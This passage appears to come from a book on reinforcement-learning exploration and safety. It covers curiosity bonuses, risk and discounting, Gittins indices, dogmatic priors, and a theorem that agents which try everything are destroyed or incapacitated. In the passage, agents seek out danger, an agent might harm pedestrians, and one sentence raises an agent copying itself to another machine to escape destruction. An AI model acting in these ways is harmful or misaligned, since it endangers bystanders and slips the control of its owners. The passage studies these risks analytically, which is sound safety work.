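### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured novelty without any counts. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two neural networks that each turn a screen into a list of numbers. The first, the *target network*, has random weights that never change. Its outputs have no meaning and only give the second network something to predict. This second network, the *predictor*, trains on the screens the agent encounters and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus for reaching a screen s is the squared prediction error:

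‖predictor(s) − target(s)‖²

The predictor's error is small when it has trained on many similar screens and large when the screen is unfamiliar. The program rescales this error to keep its size steady and adds it to the game's reward as a bonus. It then adjusts the policy with PPO, a standard learning method that makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected. Meanwhile the predictor trains on the latest screens, which lowers the bonus for seeing them again.

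In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible screen, and then nothing would look new. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with some examples of one other digit, and measured its error on unseen images of that other digit. The error was high when the predictor had seen few examples and fell as the number rose, so ordinary training did not teach it to copy the target on every image.

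They tested RND on six Atari games with sparse rewards, and compared it with plain PPO and with an older bonus based on errors in predicting the next screen. A typical run used 1.97 billion frames, which is about a year of continuous play at the console's normal speed. The final average scores were:

| Game | No bonus | Next-screen bonus | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
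| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

An agent rewarded only with the bonus, not for points, found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. OpenAI reports that when the agent received both rewards and trained on 1,024 copies of the game in parallel, each run found 20 to 22 rooms and the average score was about 10,000. One of ten smaller but longer runs found all 24 rooms and finished the first level.

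The agent rarely finished the level because the last room lies behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player has to save two keys instead of using them on nearer doors that give points immediately. The novelty bonus gave the agent too little incentive to save them.

### "Dancing with skulls"

When the agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off bridges that disappear. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behavior in *Pitfall!*.

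They suggest this may happen because dangerous states are hard to reach, so they are rarer than safer states in the agent's past experience. The predictor has then had little training on those screens, and the bonus stays high. A count-based bonus would have the same effect. Suppose the bonus falls with the square root of the number of visits. If the agent has stood on a ledge a million times and has been in the air above a skull a hundred times, the jump earns a hundred times the bonus of standing still.

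A chart of the bonus over one episode fits this explanation. Burda and colleagues link 16 of its spikes to particular events, and 12 of these came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. But this is only one episode, and they did not test the explanation experimentally, for example by making a harmless object equally hard to reach and checking whether the agent kept returning to it too. It is also unclear how long the dancing would last, because each jump trains the predictor further and should lower the bonus.

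Like UCB1's bonus, this one does not account for danger. In this game, unfamiliar screens are often dangerous, since a player who wants to survive spends little time near skulls. The same is likely in many real settings. A delivery robot that usually keeps away from the canal's edge has few images from there, so a novelty bonus would reward it more for going to the edge than for staying on the street.

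### What a death costs the agent

The game does not subtract points for a death, so how much dying penalizes the agent depends on how its designers treat the end of a game. Burda and colleagues did not count the loss of a single life as an end. At "game over", they stopped counting future points but kept counting future bonuses, including those from the next game.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" justifies counting future exploration bonuses past game over by comparing the agent with a human player, Alice, who attempts a tricky maneuver to reach what may be a secret room. If her future reward dropped to zero at game over, she might be too cautious to try, even though the real consequence for her is the boredom of replaying the beginning. Future points should not count past game over, because an agent could collect an early reward, get itself killed, and repeat this forever. In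 tests with the bonus alone, agents found more rooms when future bonuses counted past game over.

An agent rewarded for novelty can still learn to avoid dying. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), the agents received neither points nor any signal that a game had ended, so a death was just another change of screen, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents did avoid dying, because it returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. OpenAI describes an agent of this kind that tried to prolong its games of *Pong* rather than win them.

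The bonus near a skull therefore attracts the agent, while the prospect of a dull restart repels it. A simplified example shows how the two compare. Suppose that dancing earns a constant bonus b at every step with a 1% risk of game over, and that after a game over the agent needs 300 steps without any bonus to get back. With a discount factor of 0.99, which is what Burda and colleagues used for the bonus, the value V of dancing satisfies

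V = b + 0.99 × (0.99 V + 0.01 × 0.99³⁰⁰ V)

which gives about 51.5b. Without the risk, it would be 100b, so the prospect of a restart nearly halves the value of dancing. But if the agent's alternative is to stand in a familiar place where the bonus is a hundredth as large, that is worth only b. It will dance unless some safe activity earns more than about half as much bonus per step.

### Without a restart

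If game over destroyed the agent permanently, the last term of the equation would disappear and V would be about 50.3b. The agent's preference would hardly change, because at this discount factor it gives almost no weight to anything more than 300 steps away. Permanent destruction would matter a lot to the owners, however, since the agent would last only 100 steps on average.

The agent also loses its means of learning. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that agents of this kind learn about bad states only by visiting them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent can die thousands of times while it learns to time a jump, but a robot that falls into the canal may learn nothing from the fall. The view from the bottom would also earn the robot a very large novelty bonus, because no earlier image resembles it.

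Even an agent that has learned to avoid a danger may later stop avoiding it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) tested DQN on a toy problem in which a player on a hill can step only left or right. The player earns more the higher it climbs but dies if it goes too far. DQN quickly learned to turn back in time, but with further training it ended up always stepping right and began to die again. Once an agent avoids a disaster, its recent experience contains few examples of it, and the network can forget what those states are like. The paper proposes penalizing states that a second network predicts are close to a disaster, but this network must also learn from examples of disasters.

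Useful skills can decay in the same way. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) first trained an agent on the later rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, then on the whole game from the first room. While it practiced the early rooms, it lost much of its skill in the later ones. Agents that kept rehearsing their old behavior did better after about 20 million steps, when they began to reach the rooms they already knew. A novelty bonus could make such forgetting more dangerous because it sends the agent to places it seldom visits, where its skills may have decayed the most.

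### Attraction to noise

A bonus for prediction errors can also keep an agent watching something that is merely random. Suppose the agent predicts coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, so the bonus never shrinks, whereas a count-based bonus would shrink with each toss. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after an imaginary agent that cannot stop watching static on a television. OpenAI demonstrated it by putting a television that played random channels in a simulated maze.

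The older next-screen bonus had this weakness in *Montezuma's Revenge*. To keep agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves, Burda and colleagues had the game repeat the agent's previous action with 25% probability at each step. An agent at the boundary between two rooms therefore couldn't predict which one it would see next, and the rooms look quite different. The agent with the next-screen bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and scored 400 on average, less than the agent with no bonus.

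One remedy is to reward the agent when its predictions improve, rather than when they are wrong. Its predictions of a coin toss stop improving, so the reward for watching it fades. According to Burda and colleagues, such methods tend to require too much computation for large experiments. In RND, the predictor receives a screen and is trained to predict the target network's output for it. That output is always the same for a given screen, so it does not matter whether the agent could have foreseen the screen. OpenAI claimed that this made RND immune to the noisy-TV problem.

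That claim is too strong if the noise keeps producing screens that look new. An agent with RND will get less and less bonus from watching a television that switches among 20 still pictures, but static supplies endless different images. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, found a similar problem in *Pitfall!*, where blinking, moving creatures made the rooms look different each time. The bonus fell very slowly, and every agent they tested scored zero, including one with RND.

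Pecháč and colleagues also found that RND's bonus fades as the predictor catches up, and that it misses small changes within a room. They therefore trained the target network as well, so that it gives clearly different outputs for similar screens. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their best version's highest scores averaged 14,973, compared with 6,689 for RND. They believed theirs was the first method of this type to finish the first level, although an RND run in 2018 had already done so. More sensitive novelty detection might improve exploration, but it gives the agent no information about which unfamiliar states are harmful.

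The problem matters outside games because people are hard to predict. A robot rewarded for prediction errors would have a reason to stay near crowds and busy junctions, where an accident is most likely to hurt somebody.

### Exploration that emerges from retrying

Some recent work drops the bonus altogether. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, observe that exploration is useful only if the agent will face similar situations again. If it has just one try, it should take the action it currently believes to be best. Their objective, ReMax, therefore gives the agent M tries, and scores a policy by the expected value of the best of M actions drawn from it.

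Suppose that one of two actions is worth 1 and the other nothing, and that the agent thinks there is a 75% chance that the first is the good one. If it takes the first action with probability p, its ReMax score is

0.75 × (1 − (1 − p)ᴹ) + 0.25 × (1 − pᴹ)

The policy with the highest score depends on M:

| Number of tries M | First action | Second action | ReMax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.75 |
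| 2 | 75% | 25% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 63% | 37% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 57% | 43% | 0.97 |

With one try, the agent always takes the action that is more likely to be good. With two or more, repeating an action that has failed cannot improve the best result, so the agent does better by varying its actions, even without an added reward for novelty.

In another of their examples, a safe action is worth 2, and the agent thinks a second action has a 10% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. The second action is worse on average, but with M = 2 the best policy takes it about 31% of the time. This is useful if a failed try does no harm. If the bad outcome is −1,000 instead of 0, the best policy takes the second action about 0.09% of the time. The ReMax score includes the harm only when both tries are the second action, but in the world every harmful try counts, so the policy loses an average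 of 0.8 per action compared with always choosing the safe one. If the harm is a thousand times greater, the policy takes the second action about a thousand times less often, and the average loss is still about 0.8.

An agent in the middle of a game usually can't go back and try several actions from the same state. RePPO, the learning method of Nishimori and colleagues, therefore replaces real retries with the agent's estimates of what each action is worth. It also lets the number of tries, m, be a fraction. Values above 1 make the policy settle on one action more slowly. For two actions worth 0 and 1, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where p is the probability of the better action, and the slope m(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹ measures the pressure to increase p. With m = 1, the slope is always 1. With m = 1.4, the pressure weakens as the worse action becomes rarer, with the slope falling from about 0.22 when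 that action has a probability of 1% to 0.035 when its probability is 0.01%.

RePPO's results so far are good but limited. In simplified versions of four Atari games, it did best with m between 1.2 and 1.4, scoring higher than both PPO with RND and PPO with an *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping the probabilities of different actions spread out. In Craftax, a larger game of survival and exploration, RePPO earned 11.87% of the maximum reward, compared with 9.31% for PPO without a bonus and up to 11.85% for PPO with an entropy bonus. In ten full Atari games, RePPO did best with m around 0.9 to 1.0, which adds no exploration.

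*Montezuma's Revenge* was not among those ten games. Nishimori and colleagues say that their game-playing agents seemed to vary their actions at random rather than pursue information over many steps. A game whose rewards are hundreds of steps apart requires exploration sustained over many steps, so there is no evidence yet that retrying could replace a novelty bonus in such a game.

Some methods for training language models now also count only the best of several tries. *Pass@K* is the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, independently of the others, pass@K is about 63% for K = 100. Pass@K began as a performance measure, but Nishimori and colleagues list several methods from 2025 and 2026 that train models to increase it directly. Such training favors varied answers over many copies of the most likely one. With math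 problems, wrong answers waste only computing time. If the samples were commands that a model ran on a real computer, pass@K would still count one success in 100 as full success, whatever damage the other 99 commands had done.

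## An agent deciding whether to pull an untested lever: the effect of discounting

The exploration rules for bandits, game search and video games rely on shortcuts such as trial counts, random draws and novelty bonuses. In a small enough problem, an agent can instead calculate whether a trial is worthwhile. It starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the different ways the world might work, and updates them as it sees results. A *Bayes-optimal* agent always chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward, allowing for everything it might learn later. It therefore gives up immediate reward to explore only when it expects the information to increase later rewards enough, after discounting, to make up for the loss.

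### A lever that may start to pay

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two levers. The first gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. The second either never gives a reward, or gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 on every pull from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the second lever never giving a reward. It assigns a probability of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to rewards starting at step i, which is 25% for step 0, about 8% for step 1 and about 4% for step 2. The discount factor, γ, is 0.9. Cohen and colleagues multiply all values by 1 − γ, so a reward of 0.5 forever has a value of 0.5.

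Suppose the agent tries the second lever at step 0 and, if it gets nothing, uses the first lever from then on. It has a 25% chance of earning 1 forever. Otherwise it earns nothing on the first step and 0.5 on every later one, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The plan is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

Never trying the second lever is worth only 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore at some point.

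Now suppose the agent pulls the second lever at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting time up to step 100, and the probability that the lever never pays rises to 102/103. Even if the lever were certain to pay immediately in the remaining cases, another try would be worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent goes back to the first lever. It stays there because it learns nothing about the second lever while it pulls the first. If the second lever starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will never find out.

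### Adding the possibility of ruin

The worst result of a trial in this example is one wasted step. To see what danger changes, consider an illustration that is not in the paper. The untested lever pays 1 forever with probability q and ends all reward forever with probability d. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the agent goes back to the safe lever after losing one step. Trying the lever is worth q + (1 − q − d) × γ/2, and the safe lever is worth 1/2, so trying pays when

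q > ((1 − γ) + γd) / (2 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Chance of success needed, no ruin | Chance of success needed, 1% risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.99% | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Without the risk of ruin, a more patient agent tries the untested lever at lower odds of success, because it can collect the reward from a discovery for longer. In total reward, before multiplying by 1 − γ, a success gains 5 units when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, while a wasted step loses half a unit in both cases. Patience also affects when the agent gives up in the original example. After a failure at step t, the chance that the second lever ever gives a reward is 1/(t + 3). The agent stops exploring for good after a failure at step 8 or later when γ is 0.9, and at step 98 or later when γ is 0.99.

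A more patient agent also loses more from ruin. The loss is 5 units when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, in each case the same as the gain from a success. At γ = 0.9, a 1% risk of ruin hardly changes the agent's decision. At γ = 0.99, it doubles the chance of success the agent needs before pulling the lever, and at γ = 0.999 it makes the required chance eleven times as high.

As γ approaches 1, a wasted step matters less and less, and the required chance of success approaches d. Even a very patient agent will therefore gamble. With γ = 0.9999, it would accept a 1.9% risk of permanent ruin for a 2% chance of doubling its reward.

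### Harm beyond the effective horizon

Ruin in this illustration comes immediately. If it comes later, discounting can give it too little weight to affect the agent's decision. Cohen and colleagues define an agent's *effective horizon* as the number of steps after which the remaining future carries no more than a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. With a constant discount factor γ, this is the smallest k for which γᵏ is at most ε. For ε = 1%, the horizon is 44 steps when γ is 0.9, 459 steps when γ is 0.99, and 4,603 steps when γ is 0.999.

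With a discount factor γ of 0.99, harm 500 steps away gets 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66%, of the weight of immediate harm. The real time this covers depends on how often the agent acts. A robot that chooses ten actions a second would give a collision 50 seconds away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one.

Suppose the lever has a 10% risk of ruin, and compare ruin on the first step with ruin 500 steps after the trial. A machine that runs faster without oil until it seizes up is an example of delayed ruin.

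| Discount factor γ | Chance of success needed, immediate ruin | Chance of success needed, ruin after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.999 | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| 0.9999 | 10.0% | 9.5% |

When ruin is delayed, the agent with γ = 0.99 takes the most risk of the four. It would pull a lever with a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of ruin, which the other three would refuse. It gives the prize substantial weight but heavily discounts the ruin, which comes later. Designers therefore can't count on either raising or lowering the discount factor to make an agent more cautious, because the effect depends on when the gains and harms arrive.

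### The Gittins index

The calculation is much harder with several untested levers. With ten levers and 100 possible records for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations to consider. In the 1970s, John Gittins and David Jones found that an agent can avoid this by giving each lever its own score, now called the *Gittins index*, and pulling the lever with the highest score. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) describes the result as replacing one n-dimensional problem with n one-dimensional problems.

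Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, defines the index by comparing the uncertain lever with a safe one that pays a fixed amount on every pull. The index is the fixed payment at which the agent is indifferent between the two. An equivalent formula is the highest value, over all rules for when to stop pulling the lever, of

expected discounted reward until stopping / expected discounted number of pulls until stopping

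Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed but unknown success rate, and the agent considers all rates from 0 to 1 equally plausible. One simple rule is to stop at the first failure. The chance of n successes in a row is 1/(n + 1), so under this rule the ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted number of pulls is about 0.61 when γ is 0.75, 0.68 when γ is 0.9 and 0.79 when γ is 0.99. The index is at least this high, because it uses the best stopping rule. *Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary page that reprints some of Gittins's own values for γ = 0.75, gives 0.6211 for this lever.

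The lever's expected reward on the next pull is 0.5. The difference of about 0.12 is an exploration bonus whose size follows from the prior and the discount factor, so designers don't have to choose it. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that, for normally distributed rewards, more uncertainty can raise the index and never lowers it. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) adds that when the agent is very patient, the index for such rewards is close to the lever's highest plausible average reward. The exact calculation therefore makes the agent about as optimistic about unfamiliar actions as the upper-confidence-bound rules do.

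This optimism is reasonable only if the agent can abandon an action that turns out badly. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) illustrates the index with boxes that cost 1 each to open. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise each is empty. A third box is already open and contains 10. The agent can open any number of boxes but keep the contents of only one.

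If the agent could open only one more box, the first would be better, with an expected result of 11 compared with 10.6 for the second. But the agent can open the other box if it finds nothing in the one it opens first, so it is better to start with the second, which gives an expected result of 11.4 compared with 11.3. The Gittins indices of the first and second boxes are 12 and 13, so the index rule correctly selects the second.

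Now suppose that the second box contains a debt of 1,000 whenever it doesn't contain 18. Its index is still 13, because an agent that finds the debt can leave it in the box. But if opening the box carried a 1% chance of losing 1,000, the expected cost of opening it would rise from 1 to 11, and the index would fall to −7.4. An agent in the world usually has to accept the consequences of any action it tries, so it has to count the possible harm as part of the cost of looking.

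Chakravorty and Mahajan explain that the index rule is optimal because levers stay the same while the agent pulls others, so no decision is irrevocable. Scully and Terenin's more general theorem also allows one option to end the whole process. Complete ruin can therefore enter the calculation, and the untested lever in the illustration has an index of

q / (1 − γ(1 − q − d))

This is above 0.5 exactly when q is above the earlier threshold. Partial damage is harder to handle because if the robot bends an axle on the canal path, it will be slower on every other route too, and an index calculated from the canal path alone leaves out that loss.

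The theorem also requires an infinite future and a constant discount factor, according to *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015). With a fixed end date, the index rule is not exactly optimal, but it behaved almost identically to the optimal policy in that paper's experiments with two levers and short horizons.

### Why a Bayes-optimal agent may stop learning

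A Bayes-optimal agent can settle permanently on the wrong lever. Edwards points out that once choosing the safe lever is optimal, it remains optimal forever, because the agent receives no new information. He calls this *retirement*.

Suppose the safe lever pays 0.6 and γ is 0.75. The untried lever's index is slightly higher, at 0.6211, so the agent tries it. If the first pull fails, the index falls to 0.4256 in Gittins's table, and the agent switches permanently to the safe lever. There is still a 16% chance that the abandoned lever has a success rate above 0.6. The agent accepts this because the expected gain from finding out is smaller than the expected loss.

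UCB1, in contrast, would keep returning to the abandoned lever. If each trial carries some risk of harm, an agent that gives up the lever stops adding to that risk. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when doing more isn't worth the risk, especially given their theorem about what happens to agents that never stop.

Retirement doesn't make the agent safe in general. The first trial may be fatal, and the familiar action may have a rare bad outcome that hasn't happened yet. An agent that keeps meeting new actions must also keep deciding whether to try them for the first time.

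### Caution that depends on the prior

A Bayes-optimal agent's caution depends on its prior. Two agents with γ = 0.99 might both give the untested lever a 3% chance of success but disagree about the risk of ruin. The first puts that risk at 1%, so it needs at least a 2.0% chance of success to justify pulling the lever, and it pulls. The second puts the risk at 5%, which raises the minimum to 5.9%, so it does not pull. Neither has pulled the lever before, so their past experience can't show which of them is right.

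In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how strongly an agent's behavior can depend on its prior. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate and gives each one some prior weight. For any policy a computer could follow, they construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes the agent stick to that policy. This prior puts most of its weight on a world that looks ordinary while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.

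If the construction's parameter ε is 0.01, the agent gives the punishing world a probability of about 99%. All values lie between 0 and 1, so departing from the policy is worth at most about 0.0099. The agent will not depart as long as it expects more than 0.01 from following the policy. Experience can't correct the belief, because the agent would observe the same things in the punishing world and the ordinary one until it departs. In a bandit problem, the agent can get stuck on any lever that gives more than a trivial reward, however good the others are. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to a broader range of priors.

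This kind of fear does not affect an extremely impatient agent. Leike and Hutter remark that if the agent looks only one step ahead, "no threat of hell can deter it". The formula for the lever with ruin gives the same result, since when γ is 0 the agent needs a 50% chance of success regardless of d.

Leike and Hutter prove that bad priors exist, but a careful designer might not choose one. They call the dogmatic prior unnatural, though they report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. The prior matters most where mistakes are permanent, because a Bayes-optimal agent approaches the best possible performance if the environment is ergodic (so the agent can recover from mistakes) and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit.

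One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is optimal. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp that does this and overcomes a bad prior in the long run, but only by taking actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

All of these agents maximize an average, so a large enough chance of a gain can always make up for a risk of ruin. A *risk-sensitive objective* gives bad outcomes more weight than they have in the average, which lets designers set an agent's caution separately from its patience.

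A common measure of risk is the average result in the worst few percent of cases, known in finance as *conditional value at risk*. Suppose the untested lever has a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of immediate ruin, and otherwise wastes a step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the safe lever gives a total discounted reward of 50. The untested lever gives 100 after a success, 49.5 after a wasted step and 0 after ruin. Its average is about 51.5, so an agent that maximizes the average will pull it. But in the worst 5% of cases, one in five ends in ruin and the rest waste a step. The average there is 39.6, so an agent that maximizes this figure will keep to the safe lever.

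Used alone, this objective makes the agent too cautious. Even with no risk of ruin, the worst 5% of cases would average 49.5, so the agent would refuse the trial unless success were more than 95% likely. Designers can instead have the agent maximize average reward while limiting its loss in the worst cases. If the average loss in the worst 5% of cases can't exceed 1 unit, the agent can waste a step but can accept a risk of ruin of only about 1 in 2,000.

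Cohen and colleagues list several other objectives from earlier work. One maximizes the probability of avoiding the lowest possible reward, one makes the penalty for a loss grow exponentially with its size, and one plans for the least favorable of several plausible world-models. Another limits the variance of the agent's future reward, which penalizes good surprises as well as bad ones. A lever with a 5% chance of success and no risk of ruin has a variance of about 121, while one with a 5% chance of ruin and no chance of success has a variance of about 116. A limit between these values would forbid the harmless lever and allow the dangerous one.

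A risk-sensitive objective still gives little weight to distant harm if the agent discounts its losses. With γ = 0.99, ruin after 500 steps reduces total discounted reward by only about a third of a unit, so it hardly changes even the worst-case returns. To prevent this, designers would have to measure serious harm separately and give it the same weight no matter when it occurs.

The choice of percentage also matters. If the risk of ruin is 1 in 10,000, it adds only about 0.1 units to the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Averaging over only the worst 0.01% would count the full loss from ruin, but 10,000 simulated trials would contain only one case of ruin on average. If the agent has never tried the action, its estimate of the worst cases still comes from its prior or its model. An agent that wrongly believes ruin to be impossible will therefore pull the lever under any of these limits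 that allows a wasted step.

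## A theorem that agents which try everything are destroyed or incapacitated

A Bayes-optimal agent may give up on an untested lever for good, even if the lever later starts to give rewards. Designers could rule out such missed opportunities by requiring the agent to eventually do as well as possible in any environment it might face. Cohen and colleagues, who devised the lever example, proved that an agent meeting this requirement has to keep trying every course of action that remains open to it. If one of these carries a fixed chance of destroying the agent, the agent will eventually be destroyed unless it loses the ability to bring that about.

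Leike, Lattimore and colleagues had earlier stated the idea without proving it. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), they remarked that such an agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain "hidden treasure".

### Optimal in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions of the requirement in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Let h be the agent's history, meaning everything it has done and observed so far. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point on, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

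V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history grows longer. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to 0 with probability 1.

An example from Leike and colleagues shows how the two definitions differ. One lever always gives a reward of 1, the other gives none, and the agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These mistakes become so rare, with only 20 in the first million steps, that the average gap tends to 0. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 at each mistake, and the mistakes never stop, so the agent fails the strong definition. If it instead pulled the bad lever at random with probability 1/t at step t, it would satisfy both definitions. It would still make mistakes forever, about 14 on average in the first million steps, but the chance of a mistake at any given step would tend to 0.

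A *computable environment* is one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision. Its rules can be strange. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, the agent earns a reward only when it correctly labels the current step number as prime or composite. Other computable environments behave normally for a million steps and then change.

Both definitions measure value from the agent's current position. The robot at the bottom of the canal is acting optimally if nothing it does makes any difference. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, acknowledge that an agent which destroys itself on the first step meets the definition. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) makes the same point with two untested actions, one leading to Heaven and the other to Hell. An agent in Hell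 counts as a success because all actions there are equally bad.

Low regret is a much stricter requirement, because it compares the agent with a policy that never entered the trap. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps when placed in environments that have them. The theorem shows that agents meeting even the more lenient requirement fall into traps too.

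### The theorem

Suppose that an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and that its environment satisfies the No Heaven Assumption, explained below. Then for any event E, with probability 1,

E happens, or E becomes inaccessible.

An *event* is anything that could be determined from a complete record of the agent's unending run, such as whether the robot ever falls into the canal. A *context* is a kind of situation that a program can recognise from the history so far, such as being on the towpath with a charged battery. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some context keeps recurring forever and, whenever it occurs, following a fixed computable rule for the next k steps would cause the event with a probability greater than ε, where k and ε are also fixed and ε is above 0. Otherwise, the event "becomes inaccessible".

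For the robot's fall, the rule could be to drive towards the water for five steps, with a 50% chance of going over the edge each time. If the robot keeps returning to the towpath, the fall is accessible infinitely often.

The *No Heaven Assumption* is that the agent's value never approaches 1, or formally that

lim sup V(h) ≠ 1 with probability 1.

The agent may receive the maximum reward repeatedly, but not on nearly every step of its effective horizon. A robot that averages 0.6 per delivery satisfies this condition. An agent that had already found a permanent source of maximum reward could stop exploring, because no discovery could improve on it.

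Cohen and colleagues take their title, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, from the case where E is the agent's destruction. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, but an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine before either happened. The theorem covers every event, so it holds under any definition of destruction.

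The theorem also covers harm to other people. Knocking a pedestrian into the canal is an event, so the robot will eventually either do it or lose the means to do it. Not every possible harm will necessarily occur, because an agent that has destroyed itself can no longer cause most of the others. The theorem doesn't establish which harm comes first.

The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, since it says only that the event happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. An event is regularly accessible only if its context takes up more than a vanishing share of all steps. If the canal froze only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a weakly optimal robot could stay off the ice forever.

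### Why the agent has to try everything

The main step in the proof is a "try everything" lemma. It states that a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable course of action infinitely often, for any number of steps in a row, from any context that keeps recurring.

To see why, suppose the robot often passes a frozen stretch of canal but crosses the ice only nine times, ever. Now imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the tenth crossing, after which the robot receives the maximum reward forever. Because the robot never makes a tenth crossing, its history is the same in both worlds, and it cannot tell from its observations which one it is in.

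In the second world, the best policy at the edge of the ice is to cross, which has a value of 1. The robot's policy earns only what it earns in the real world, which is below 1 by some margin under the No Heaven Assumption. This gap reappears every time the robot reaches the ice, so it does not tend to 0. If a program can simulate the first world, a program can also simulate the second, so the robot fails to be optimal in at least one computable environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The robot must therefore cross a tenth time, and the same argument applies to every later crossing.

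This argument treats the crossing as a single action. If the crossing takes m steps, the same argument applies to each step in turn. A robot that completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often is infinitely often one step away from the possible reward, so it must also take the last step infinitely often.

The rest of the proof is short. Each attempt causes the event with a probability of at least ε, so after n separate attempts the chance that it has not happened is at most

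(1 − ε)ⁿ

This tends to 0 as n grows, and the number of attempts has no limit, so the event happens with probability 1.

The argument holds even if a reward on the ice is unlikely, because the guarantee covers every computable world, and far-fetched worlds count as much as plausible ones. The robot also cannot rule out the reward by gathering evidence, because a thousand bad crossings are still consistent with a reward on the next. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not find out.

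If the risk per step never falls below some fixed level, the earlier formula for repeated risks already shows that the agent cannot survive forever. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate without resets, contrasts this with resetting the agent at regular intervals, which limits the risk within each interval. The theorem also applies when the agent explores less and less often and its risk per step tends to 0. An agent that explores with probability 1/n² at step n may well survive, as the earlier figures for random picks showed, but it cannot be strongly optimal.

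### Three agents that explore enough

Simple exploration rules do not meet the guarantee. Suppose a reward is available only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and an agent explores at random with probability 1/t at step t. Over its entire run, the expected number of times it explores on those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent whose exploration declines more slowly can still miss even rarer events. They discuss three agents that do explore enough, each of which starts with a prior over all computable environments and updates it as it acts.

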